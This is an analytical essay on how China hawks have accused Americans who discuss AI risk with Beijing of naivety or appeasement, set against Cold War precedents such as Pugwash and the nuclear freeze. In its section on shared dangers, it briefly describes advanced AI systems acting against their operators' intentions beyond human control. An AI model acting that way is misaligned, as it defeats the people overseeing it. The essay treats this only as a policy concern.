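# Accusations of naivety against Americans who engage China on AI risk

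## Who in the United States talks to China about AI risk, and how?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival. Since at least 2019, Americans have also been meeting Chinese counterparts to discuss the technology's risks. The Americans include cabinet secretaries and diplomats, as well as retired officials, university researchers and staff at policy institutes. Much of the discussion concerns frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, and the harm those models could do to both countries. Engagement is the usual word for such direct contact, whether or not the participants want an agreement.

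Many critics of engagement are China hawks, people who favour a confrontational policy toward Beijing and doubt that it keeps agreements. They have called the Americans involved naive, accused them of appeasing a rival, and described them as tools of the Chinese government. Whether such a charge fits depends partly on the kind of meeting involved. A Treasury secretary acting on the president's orders and a professor at an off-the-record workshop are both "talking to China", but they have different powers and answer to different people.

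### Three kinds of channel

Diplomats classify these meetings by who takes part. In Track I, serving officials hold official talks on behalf of their governments. Each government pays for its own delegation, and the officials report to superiors who can act on what they hear. The standard example on AI is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, which met Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

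Track II talks are unofficial meetings between private experts, often retired officials, who may brief their governments afterwards. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their Track II dialogue on the digital economy. Former officials, academics, think-tank researchers and people from industry spoke off the record in Beijing for four days. They then published a joint statement, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). Its recommendations to both governments included a commitment not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres and a standing discussion among leading AI companies and safety experts about systems that escape human control.

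Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity, which lets them listen and suggest ideas without committing anyone. The Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Honolulu, ran a dialogue of this kind on nuclear weapons with Chinese partners from the mid-2000s until 2019. The participants in the 2025 Beijing meeting wanted Track II work to lead to Track 1.5 talks and then to official ones.

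The institutions that convene unofficial meetings generally fund them with money raised from foundations, companies and other donors. The Brookings Institution, a Washington policy institute that runs one of these dialogues, names its donors in its annual reports but doesn't say in its 2026 account of the dialogue who pays for it.

R. David Edelman, a former US official who now directs a technology and national security project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how Track II discussions reach governments on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each problem, so they rely on outsiders to do that work. The outsiders explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can then take up an idea or walk away from it with what Edelman called "total deniability".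 Participants can pass on information and lend their names to a proposal, but they can't promise anything on Washington's behalf or grant concessions that only a government can make.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Edelman was describing a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings has run since October 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Tsinghua side. Each side has also published research reports on the project and three reports on terminology.

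The work on terminology deals with a practical obstacle. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security. Participants in the digital economy talks of 2025 noted that it doesn't quite match the American phrase "AI security", which tends to refer to weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. Two delegations could therefore agree to cooperate on *anquan* while having different projects in mind.

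The American participants include Edelman and Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and helped run an earlier state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, while in government. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, is a leading figure on the Chinese side. Edelman said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments don't trust each other on these issues. Hass said that he had heard scepticism about Track II both in government and after leaving it, and that progress seemed to come in jumps, with some rounds producing none.

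MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the Track II dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva. That is plausible, since private experts had been working through the subject for more than four years before the officials met. But they don't trace any particular idea from the private sessions to the official talks. Track II attracts governments because it is deniable, but this also makes its influence hard to demonstrate and easy for both supporters and critics to overestimate.

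### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The official channel is younger than the private one and has been open less steadily.

- **November 2023:** President Joe Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and agree to begin government talks on AI.
- **May 2024:** Officials from both countries meet in Geneva for the first session.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi both affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a shared declaration and creates no formal obligation.
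- **May 2024 to May 2026:** Geneva has no successor. Apart from the leaders' nuclear statement, official discussion of AI risk stops for about two years.
- **May 2026:** President Donald Trump visits Beijing, and the two governments agree to start a new official dialogue on AI.
- **September 2026:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng hold the first session shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. At the summit the two sides agree on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
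- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

During the two-year gap, most continuing contact was private. Participants in the October 2025 Beijing meeting wrote that Track II was often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on questions officials weren't addressing. So for much of this period, the Americans most visibly in touch with China about AI held no government office and had no administration backing them when someone objected.

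The newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Bessent gave the talks planned for 2026, which revived the dialogue, a narrow aim of stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, while the official Chinese announcement gave no details of scope. Reuters' Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called the talks the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the session had been part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

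*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed at that session that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the summit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for these notifications, and both governments confirmed it, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with its next meeting due by November. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain.

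Those gaps remained two months later. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for the next session or said who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observed that neither side had explained how it would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20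 summit in Miami.

### What the talks are about

Three dangers recur across the official and private channels. The first is AI in nuclear command, where a system that misreads a warning, or pushes a recommendation on commanders with minutes to decide, could help start a nuclear war. The second is misuse by non-state actors, such as a terrorist group that uses a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The third is loss of human control, in which an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

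Xiao adds in the Tsinghua essays that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government attacked by one may be unable to tell whether the system malfunctioned or the other country acted deliberately. This problem explains much of the interest in an incident channel, since a prompt message saying the attack was an accident would be useful if the recipient believed it.

### Why one side's risk reduction looks like the other's advantage

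American specialists could show Chinese colleagues how they test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, and how they train it to refuse. The Americans would be doing this to protect themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for such help less reliably than American models did. Most Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, so a weakness in one can harm people far from China.

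A hawk can see the same session as free engineering advice, because several methods that make a model safer also make it a better product. Alignment research, for example, aims to get a model to do what its users intend, which is as useful to an army as to a hospital. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment among the topics on which officials could usefully exchange information, along with testing protocols and red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. Whether an exchange helps a rival depends on how much detail the specialists go into and how much of it is already public. Outsiders usually can't check the level of detail, because the meetings are closed.

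In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it limited access to partners who would use the model to repair their systems. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Access could have helped Chinese banks and utilities fix their own flaws, which would have made everyone a little safer from criminals, but it could also have helped Chinese state hackers find flaws in American systems.

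Talks about AI safety can also become a place to press for looser export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. These controls are among Washington's main means of staying ahead, and Roytburg reported that loosening them was one of Xi's chief requests at the September summit. The private statement of October 2025 covered both subjects. Its signatories called for cooperation on AI safety and urged both governments to move from broad chip restrictions toward permits for chips without national security implications. They also recommended joint research and easier visas for Chinese scholars in the semiconductor and AI fields. Someone who supports safety cooperation may reject the other recommendations, and critics who object to those can easily come to distrust the call for cooperation too.

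Americans can talk to China about AI safety while still restricting its access to chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter chip controls, wrote that such controls need not rule out cooperation with China on safety, as long as chips are not on the agenda. After Shenzhen, Bessent similarly defended the understanding on military AI as unrelated to competition, and said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

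There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if American negotiators press China to restrict its open models on safety grounds, Beijing will see a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments defined by the United States alone. In July 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators were attributing Washington's interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race. They treat asking for talks as a sign of weakness, much as American hawks do when they criticize their own negotiators.

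The two governments have also wanted different things from official AI talks. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published by Geopolitechs, says that Beijing approached the earlier talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks once did, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing technological risk. An American who attends for the narrower purpose may believe, correctly, that no secrets or chips changed hands, but a hawk who thinks Beijing wanted the meeting for its own sake will see holding it as a concession.

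## What do critics mean by "naive", "appeasement" and "useful idiot"?

A hawk who regards meeting with China about AI risk as a concession will probably call it appeasement. The same hawk may also call the Americans who attend naive, or useful idiots, an insult for people who unknowingly serve a hostile power's aims. These are different charges, though critics often use the words interchangeably, and someone can be guilty of one but not another.

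### Four different accusations

Suppose an American biologist flies to Beijing for a two-day workshop on how to stop terrorists from using AI to make pathogens. A critic who calls her naive is claiming that she holds a mistaken belief about the Chinese government, perhaps that it will keep a promise it means to break. To prove this, the critic has to show what she believed and that the evidence available at the time pointed the other way. A broken promise isn't enough, because she may have given Beijing only a one-in-five chance of keeping it and thought the trip worthwhile at those odds. Her sincerity wouldn't help her case, since naive people are sincere almost by definition. Notes in which she planned for cheating, or a proposal that relied on inspection, would count heavily in her defence.

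Appeasement means making concessions to a rival in the hope of avoiding conflict, and critics who use the word also imply that the concessions invite further demands. To support the charge, a critic has to name what the American side gave up, show that it got too little in return and, ideally, show that Beijing then demanded more. A concession alone is weak evidence of appeasement, because ordinary bargaining involves concessions too. Motive hardly matters, since a negotiator who sees the rival clearly may still give way out of weakness or to gain time.

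The biologist can't appease anyone in this strict sense because she has no chips to license or sanctions to lift, although she could argue for a policy that would. If she hands over nothing but comes home believing an empty assurance, she has been naive without appeasing Beijing. A government can also appease without being naive, by trading away something valuable while fully expecting the other side to cheat. Hawks who count the meeting itself as a concession need to prove it, as they would any other concession. If Washington delayed a new export control to keep a summit on the calendar, the delay is a concession anyone can identify, and a much larger one than a photograph of two delegations.

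Calling the biologist a useful idiot means claiming that she advances one of Beijing's aims without realising it. Agreement between her views and Beijing's can't prove this, because both governments want to keep pathogens away from terrorists, so she can serve both countries' aims at once. Better evidence would be a Chinese plan to use people like her, followed by signs that it worked, such as a change in what she argued for after her contact with Chinese officials began. The charge weakens if she already held the same view before that contact.

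Calling someone a "useful idiot" assumes she is sincere, which makes the accusation awkward to answer. She may insist that nobody is manipulating her, but someone who was being manipulated without knowing it would say the same. Documents from the other side are often the best evidence, and they tend to come out decades later, if at all.

Disloyalty means knowingly serving a foreign power, so the charge depends on the person's intentions. The evidence would be secret payments, instructions from a Chinese handler or private reports back to one. An open agenda and disclosed funding are evidence against the charge, though not conclusive. Accusing someone of disloyalty also contradicts the milder accusations if they are made against the same person over the same conduct, because someone who knowingly works for Beijing isn't its dupe.

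### Lenin and Munich

Nobody has found the phrase "useful idiot" in Lenin's writings, although people often credit it to him. When the columnist William Safire looked into the phrase in 1987, a librarian at the Library of Congress searched Lenin's works for it without success. The *Yale Book of Quotations* concluded that the attribution "seems to be a myth" (O'Toole, 2010, in *Quote*).

The phrase "useful idiot" is older than the Cold War. Word Histories' *'useful idiot'* (2021) traces an isolated use to an 1864 London article about Émile Ollivier, a French politician whose critics called him a turncoat and a traitor for voting for a government bill that looked like an improvement on the existing law. The modern sense came much later. In *Useful Idiots, Koristne Budale, Useful Innocents, Useful Fools* (2019), Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, dates the first exact English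 match to 6 April 1948. "Koristne Budale" is a Yugoslav phrase that one English translation softened to "useful innocents".

The phrase "useful idiot" seems to have been credited to Lenin only after it was already in use. The quotation scholar Fred Shapiro reported in *USEFUL IDIOTS* (2014) that the earliest attribution to Lenin he had found was in a newspaper article of July 1961. He later found an apparent 1951 example in a book on Italy. O'Toole (2014), in *USEFUL IDIOTS*, noted that a June 1948 New York Times article containing the phrase was also about Italian politics, and suggested that, if the 1951 citation checks out, writers on Italy had reassigned the phrase to Lenin. Crediting Lenin strengthens the insult because it makes a Western accusation sound like a Communist leader's confession.

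"Appeasement" had a respectable meaning before 1938. British politicians used it to mean calming international grievances, and Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain used it to describe his own policy. In September 1938 Chamberlain met Adolf Hitler at Munich, and Britain and France agreed that Germany should take the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had called it his last territorial demand in Europe, but German troops occupied Prague in March 1939 and Germany invaded Poland that September.

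Munich meets every condition of the strict charge of appeasement, including a large concession and a further demand within months, though Chamberlain's defenders argue that the agreement gave Britain a year to rearm. People who invoke Munich today imply a similar outcome, often when discussing meetings at which nobody has yet conceded anything.

### Henry Wallace in 1948

In 2026 the columnist Jack Butler attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for seeking cooperation with China on AI. In a column that appears in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), he compared Sanders to Henry Wallace, Franklin Roosevelt's vice-president from 1941 to 1945. Butler wrote that the Soviets had fooled Wallace and that Communists had run his 1948 presidential campaign. These are two separate charges, and the evidence does not support them equally.

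Wallace wanted an accommodation with Moscow. President Harry Truman dismissed him as commerce secretary in 1946 for attacking the administration's firmer line, and Wallace ran against Truman in 1948 as the candidate of the new Progressive Party. In November 1947, Truman's adviser Clark Clifford gave him a strategy memorandum that recommended isolating Wallace by identifying him with the Communists in the public mind. In March 1948, Truman said he would not accept the support of "Henry Wallace and his Communists". Wallace won about 2.4 per cent of the vote.

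Wallace's own later account supports the charge of naivety. In 1944 he toured Kolyma, a region of Soviet labour camps, and praised what he saw after his hosts hid the prisoners from him. He broke with the Progressives in 1950 by supporting the American war effort in Korea. In a 1952 article titled "Where I Was Wrong", he admitted that he had misjudged Stalin's government.

The charge about the campaign is partly right. The Communist Party backed it, and party members held important positions in it. John Abt, the Progressives' general counsel, acknowledged his own membership decades later. Delegates at the Progressive convention also voted down a statement saying they did not endorse any country's foreign policy wholesale. But the claim that Communists "ran" the campaign goes too far, since Wallace had his own reasons for running and many of his supporters were ordinary New Deal liberals.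 He held no office in 1948 and had nothing to concede to Moscow, so at most he recommended appeasement. Historians have not shown that he knowingly worked for the Soviet Union.

### The State Department's China specialists

After the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies blamed a small group of American diplomats. Two of them, John Service and John Paton Davies, had reported from China during the Second World War that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government was corrupt and losing support. They expected the Communists to win and wanted Washington to keep contact with them. Patrick Hurley had already accused career diplomats of siding with the Communists when he resigned as ambassador in 1945. McCarthy went beyond criticising the diplomats' judgement and accused them of treachery.

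In 1945 Service lent copies of his reports to the editor of *Amerasia*, a left-wing journal, which gave his accusers material to use against him. The FBI arrested him, but a grand jury declined to indict. In 1950 the Democratic majority of a Senate subcommittee called McCarthy's charges a fraud and a hoax. The government's Loyalty Review Board nevertheless found "reasonable doubt" about Service's loyalty in December 1951, and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, dismissed him. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the State Department had broken its own rules. Service got his job back, but the Court did not rule on his loyalty.

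Davies went through several investigations. The last board did not find him disloyal, but it decided that he lacked judgement, discretion and reliability, and John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, dismissed him in 1954. The department restored his security clearance in 1969.

The diplomats were right about who would win but less reliable about what the winners would be like. Davies later acknowledged that he had underestimated the Chinese Communists' commitment to ideology, and a fair critic could have called that naive. But the error was correctable, and Washington needed the diplomats' reporting. The loyalty investigations were a poor way to correct it because they focused on whether the diplomats had served the Communists rather than on how accurate their reports had been.

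### Pugwash and the Senate

The Pugwash conferences were the closest Cold War equivalent to today's Track II talks. Scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist who openly favoured friendship with Moscow, helped pay for the meeting. The scientists wanted to slow the arms race, and much of their early discussion was about how inspectors could verify a ban on nuclear tests.

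Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, denounced the Pugwash meetings as "communist conclaves". The subcommittee published his staff's 139-page study, *Pugwash conferences*, in 1961, though some accounts date it to 1960. The historian Paul Rubinson recounts the episode in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). Dodd portrayed the Soviet scientists as captives of political dogma who came to exploit the conferences, and the Americans as unwitting dupes who couldn't compete with them, which is very close to calling the Americans useful idiots. According to Rubinson, Dodd's sources were favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*.

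Dodd was right about the Soviet side. Fabian Lüscher, who worked from Soviet archives for the same volume, found that the Communist Party controlled the choice of delegates, gave them directives and kept them under surveillance. After a conference in Moscow in 1960, the Soviet scientists assured the party that they had kept to its line. In their internal report, they also singled out some of the Americans, including the biochemist Paul Doty, for repeatedly provoking disputes, which undercuts Dodd's picture of the Americans. Lüscher is cautious about how far the party's control reached, since little evidence survives of what delegates told one another informally.

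The meetings had propaganda value for the Soviet government, but they also gave the American government information it couldn't easily have found elsewhere. Jerome Wiesner, who attended the Moscow meeting and then became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. He wrote in 1987 that his Pugwash contacts had been very important in his efforts to achieve a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a limited ban in August 1963, and Rubinson credits the Pugwash scientists with an active part in it.

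Critics had better reason to doubt Soviet promises. Of the 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences who answered an early survey, 13 opposed the meetings, citing distrust of Soviet intentions and questioning whether scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. During hearings on the treaty in 1963, senators accused Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while their government planned new tests. The Soviet Union had abandoned a testing moratorium in 1961. But Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators that the treaty did not rest on trust. An American who thinks very little of the other party can still support an agreement if the United States can detect violations and respond to them.

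Eaton was a more awkward problem, because his money made the conferences look less independent even though it wasn't Soviet. Soviet officials gave him the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and his opponents brought it up constantly. By 1959 the organisers had begun to raise most of their money elsewhere, and according to an October 1960 account by the Federation of American Scientists, they turned down even his technical help with the Moscow conference. But they remained short of cash, and in 1967 an American fundraiser asked him for another $10,000.

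The dispute resumed in 1964, when the subcommittee published a second study, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*. That year a conference in Czechoslovakia issued a press release mentioning that one working group unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior Soviet specialist, complained that the conference had endorsed Soviet policy and served Soviet propaganda. Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, replied that discussions with influential Eastern European scientists were worth giving the Soviets a small propaganda advantage. Frank Long, another American participant, conceded that the statement had been rather hard on the American position. Many people in the West also disliked the plan, and Washington soon dropped it, so none of this proves manipulation. Some on the European left suspected the American group of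 working for the CIA, and its members spent more time worrying about that accusation than about Dodd's.

President Lyndon Johnson worried about critics like Dodd. His staff refused to send the 1964 conference a routine greeting, and a State Department official explained that a greeting might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Johnson remembered how the Communist victory in China had hurt Truman, and he said Dodd could destroy him by calling him soft on communism. Rubinson found little evidence that anyone would have attacked Johnson over Pugwash. Johnson also disliked taking foreign policy advice from scientists, so fear of Dodd was only part of the reason the group lost its access.

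### Reagan and the nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s a large American movement campaigned for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan said in October 1982 that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating its honest supporters. Pressed for evidence on 11 November, he repeated that the overwhelming majority were sincere, but said there was no question about "foreign agents that were sent to help instigate and help create" the movement. His words are among the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). Reagan was in effect calling most supporters useful idiots for hostile foreign agents.

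The next day his spokesman offered reporters a reading list of magazine articles and State Department reports on Soviet propaganda. John Barron's *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, which had appeared in Reader's Digest that October, was on the list. It argued that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had helped to organise the freeze campaign, and pointed to a Soviet embassy official at one of the campaign's early meetings in Washington. Freeze organisers answered that they had invited Soviet speakers for information and that everyone knew who the speakers were. Randall Forsberg, a founder of the campaign, replied to Reagan in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. Forsberg counted only three specific allegations in Barron's article. One was that the campaign's founding meeting took place a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze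 in a speech. Forsberg had drafted the campaign's call for a freeze in 1980, before the speech.

The Soviet Union did try to influence the Western peace movement, sometimes with money. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July 1982 that the KGB had secretly passed funds to the American Communist Party. Party members held the key posts in the US Peace Council, the American affiliate of the World Peace Council, the largest Soviet front organisation. Both councils helped plan a demonstration of some 500,000 people in New York in June 1982. KGB officers had asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings and hand out leaflets. Denmark had expelled a KGB officer in October 1981 for funding pro-freeze work. In *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, Siegel (2026) criticises Reagan's charge but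 acknowledges that the World Peace Council also paid some Western peace groups.

However, O'Malley did not attribute the size of the New York crowd to Communist groups. Edward Boland, the committee's Democratic chairman, concluded that the hearings provided "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement". Siegel quotes another of his conclusions, that Soviet agents had "no significant influence" on it. An FBI report released the following March similarly found that Moscow did not "directly control or manipulate" the movement, according to *Freeze movement not led by USSR* (1983), an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily.

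The Wall Street Journal thought Boland had rebutted a claim that nobody was making. Its December 1982 editorial, included in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), accepted that most protesters were sincere but accused them of being careless about Communist connections. It drew on the FBI's view that the US Peace Council had reportedly tried to turn the New York protest against the United States and away from the Soviet Union. The Journal had seen no banners there about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and suspected that the effort had worked.

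That is a more careful version of the useful-idiot charge, but its last step is weak. Americans protesting in New York had an obvious reason to address their own government, whatever the Peace Council wanted. Government analysts who followed Soviet media also reported in November 1982 that the freeze movement's strength seemed to have surprised Soviet commentators that spring. That would be odd if Moscow had built the movement, though propaganda writers might not have known what the KGB was doing. By the time of the analysts' report, nearly 11 million Americans had voted for freeze measures in eight states and the District of Columbia.

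Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union accused Reagan of returning to McCarthy's tactics, a comparison that reappeared in the AI disputes of 2026. White House staff defended Reagan but narrowed his claim. In January 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff described Reagan's remark as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence", and advised him to say no more than he already had. The published testimony supported this narrower claim, at least on Soviet attempts at influence and the planning of the New York rally, but did not establish that foreign agents had helped to create the freeze movement.

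## What did critics say about the official talks of 2023 and 2024?

On 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, The Washington Times (2023) reported that Biden's plan for AI talks was "facing pressure from critics" who considered China's government untrustworthy. The story names only one such critic, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who studied Chinese disinformation at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, but he had urged Biden to raise AI with Xi.

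Beauchamp-Mustafaga's RAND commentary, *Biden Should Call China's Bluff on Responsible AI* (2023), came out the day before the summit, so he wasn't reacting to the plan. He did accuse China of lying, because Beijing had just declared its opposition to using AI for disinformation, although Microsoft had reported two months earlier that China-affiliated actors were already experimenting with AI-generated images. But he thought the lie gave Biden an opening to seek a joint pledge that the two leaders would not use AI to manipulate each other's populations. He considered China's record on such pledges very poor, and he valued this one mainly because Washington could use it to hold Beijing to account in public.

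The story also quotes Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who was promoting a bill to keep a human involved in any decision to launch nuclear weapons. Markey pointed out that nothing Xi told Biden would bind the next two presidents. This is an argument for passing a law, and supporters of talks can agree with it.

### What Republicans attacked at Woodside

The agreement at the Woodside summit to hold AI talks gave opponents little to criticize. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a modest deliverable", since neither government had explained what form the talks would take, and the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. Republicans in Congress were much harsher that week, but their criticism was of the summit as a whole.

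Twenty-two Republican senators objected the day before the leaders met. In a statement published as *Hagerty, Risch, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2023), they accused the administration of believing that "we can still change China", which they called "divorced from reality". This was an accusation of naivety, but it was about trade, fentanyl, Taiwan and Americans in Chinese prisons, and the senators didn't mention AI.

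Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Young Kim, chair of its Indo-Pacific subcommittee, told Biden to work with friendly countries and "not to appease authoritarian adversaries", according to a column in The Washington Times (2023). They issued their statement before anyone knew what the summit would produce. Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and 12 other Republicans complained in a letter to Biden that the administration had sacrificed competitive measures for "aimless, zombie-like engagement".

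One former official in the same column, Paula DeSutter, did address AI. She had led the State Department's work on verifying arms agreements under President George W. Bush. Before the summit, the press had reported that Biden and Xi might agree to limit the use of AI in nuclear weapons decisions. DeSutter said that China had luckily "yet to fully grasp" how much it could gain from unverified arms control, and she hoped the reported deal would not help it learn. The leaders announced no such deal at Woodside, and their statement on nuclear weapons came a year later.

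Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute, argued in *Less Than Nothing to Show for Failed Biden-Xi Summit* (Burack, 2023) that dialogue itself might do harm because Beijing uses recurring meetings to delay American action. Officials who want the next meeting to go ahead put off sanctions that might disrupt it. Beijing can also punish Washington by cancelling talks, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

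Burack also named specific concessions, which most people who complain of appeasement don't do. The administration had lifted human rights sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute in return for renewed cooperation on fentanyl. It had also held back sanctions and export controls after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. These were real concessions, whether or not the administration got enough in return. But Burack's article never mentions AI. His argument gives a reason to watch for delays in chip policy when AI talks are scheduled, but it doesn't show that any occurred.

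### Gordon Chang's "trap"

Gordon Chang, who wrote *The Coming Collapse of China*, opposed AI talks in a post-summit commentary for the Gatestone Institute. He was answering two supporters of talks. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had said Washington should welcome China's interest in discussing AI rules. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, had said even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

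Chang shares their fear of automated launches. He retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when alarms reported five American missiles. Petrov rightly distrusted the alarms, which had gone off because a satellite detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Chang thinks a machine in Petrov's place would have fired. He still rejects an agreement because he believes no country could enforce it. Neither the United States nor China would let foreigners read millions of lines of military code, or station inspectors in its facilities to check each update.

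Chang cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. It has no means of enforcement, and he says that China kept weapons facilities in spite of it. He also says that China deliberately spread COVID-19 abroad, but offers no evidence. He argues that if Washington signed another unenforceable agreement, it might keep its word and give up the advantage that AI provides in aiming conventional weapons.

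Finally, Chang argues that China wants to talk because it is behind and hopes an agreement will help it catch up. He quotes Hamlet Yousef, an investor in military technology, who predicted that China would ask for looser restrictions on advanced semiconductors because it "doesn't do anything for free". Chang concludes that China's interest in talks is a trap.

Chang's concern about verification is well founded. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who prepared the proposal for AI talks with his Chinese counterpart, later acknowledged on PBS that inspections and overflights make compliance with nuclear agreements much easier to check. But verification matters most when one side's restraint depends on the other's. The State Department had already declared that only humans would make American decisions to use nuclear weapons, and was pressing China and Russia to do the same. If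 the United States intends to follow that rule anyway, Chinese cheating wouldn't make the American promise any more burdensome. Chang would have to argue that a nuclear promise leads to limits on conventional weapons, and he doesn't explain how that would happen.

### Cooperation that China must earn

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington policy institute, made a broader case against cooperation with China seven weeks before Geneva. In *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), published by Force Distance Times and also on FDD's website, they acknowledged a compelling argument for cooperation, that a government may need a rival's help with problems that threaten every country. They cited successes such as the treaty banning landmines. But they thought the argument failed with China because Beijing exploits the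 cooperation of others.

Their evidence is a list of earlier disappointments:

- **Nuclear power:** The American company Westinghouse agreed in 2006 to build reactors in China. Organisations with ties to the Chinese government stole its designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.
- **North Korea:** China voted for United Nations sanctions and then ignored appeals to stop helping banned fuel reach the country.
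- **Climate:** Beijing made repeated pledges at UN conferences while building new coal plants at a record rate.
- **COVID-19:** Beijing withheld important information about the virus early in the pandemic. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also consider a laboratory origin likely, which nobody has proved.

They expected the same pattern with AI, and thought the incentives were worse because the Communist Party treats the technology as a military contest. They predicted that Beijing would offer cooperation on safety in exchange for American chips and data. It would help write agreements that slowed American companies, break them, and then demand further concessions in return for future compliance. Meanwhile, it would use its influence over international standards to favour Chinese firms.

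The Westinghouse case supports the critics best, because the partnership put valuable designs within reach of people who wanted to steal them. But it is also the least similar to a one- or two-day meeting between officials, who bring no such designs. The climate example shows only that Beijing promises more than it delivers, which would be a reason to put little value on a Chinese promise about AI, but not to avoid hearing one.

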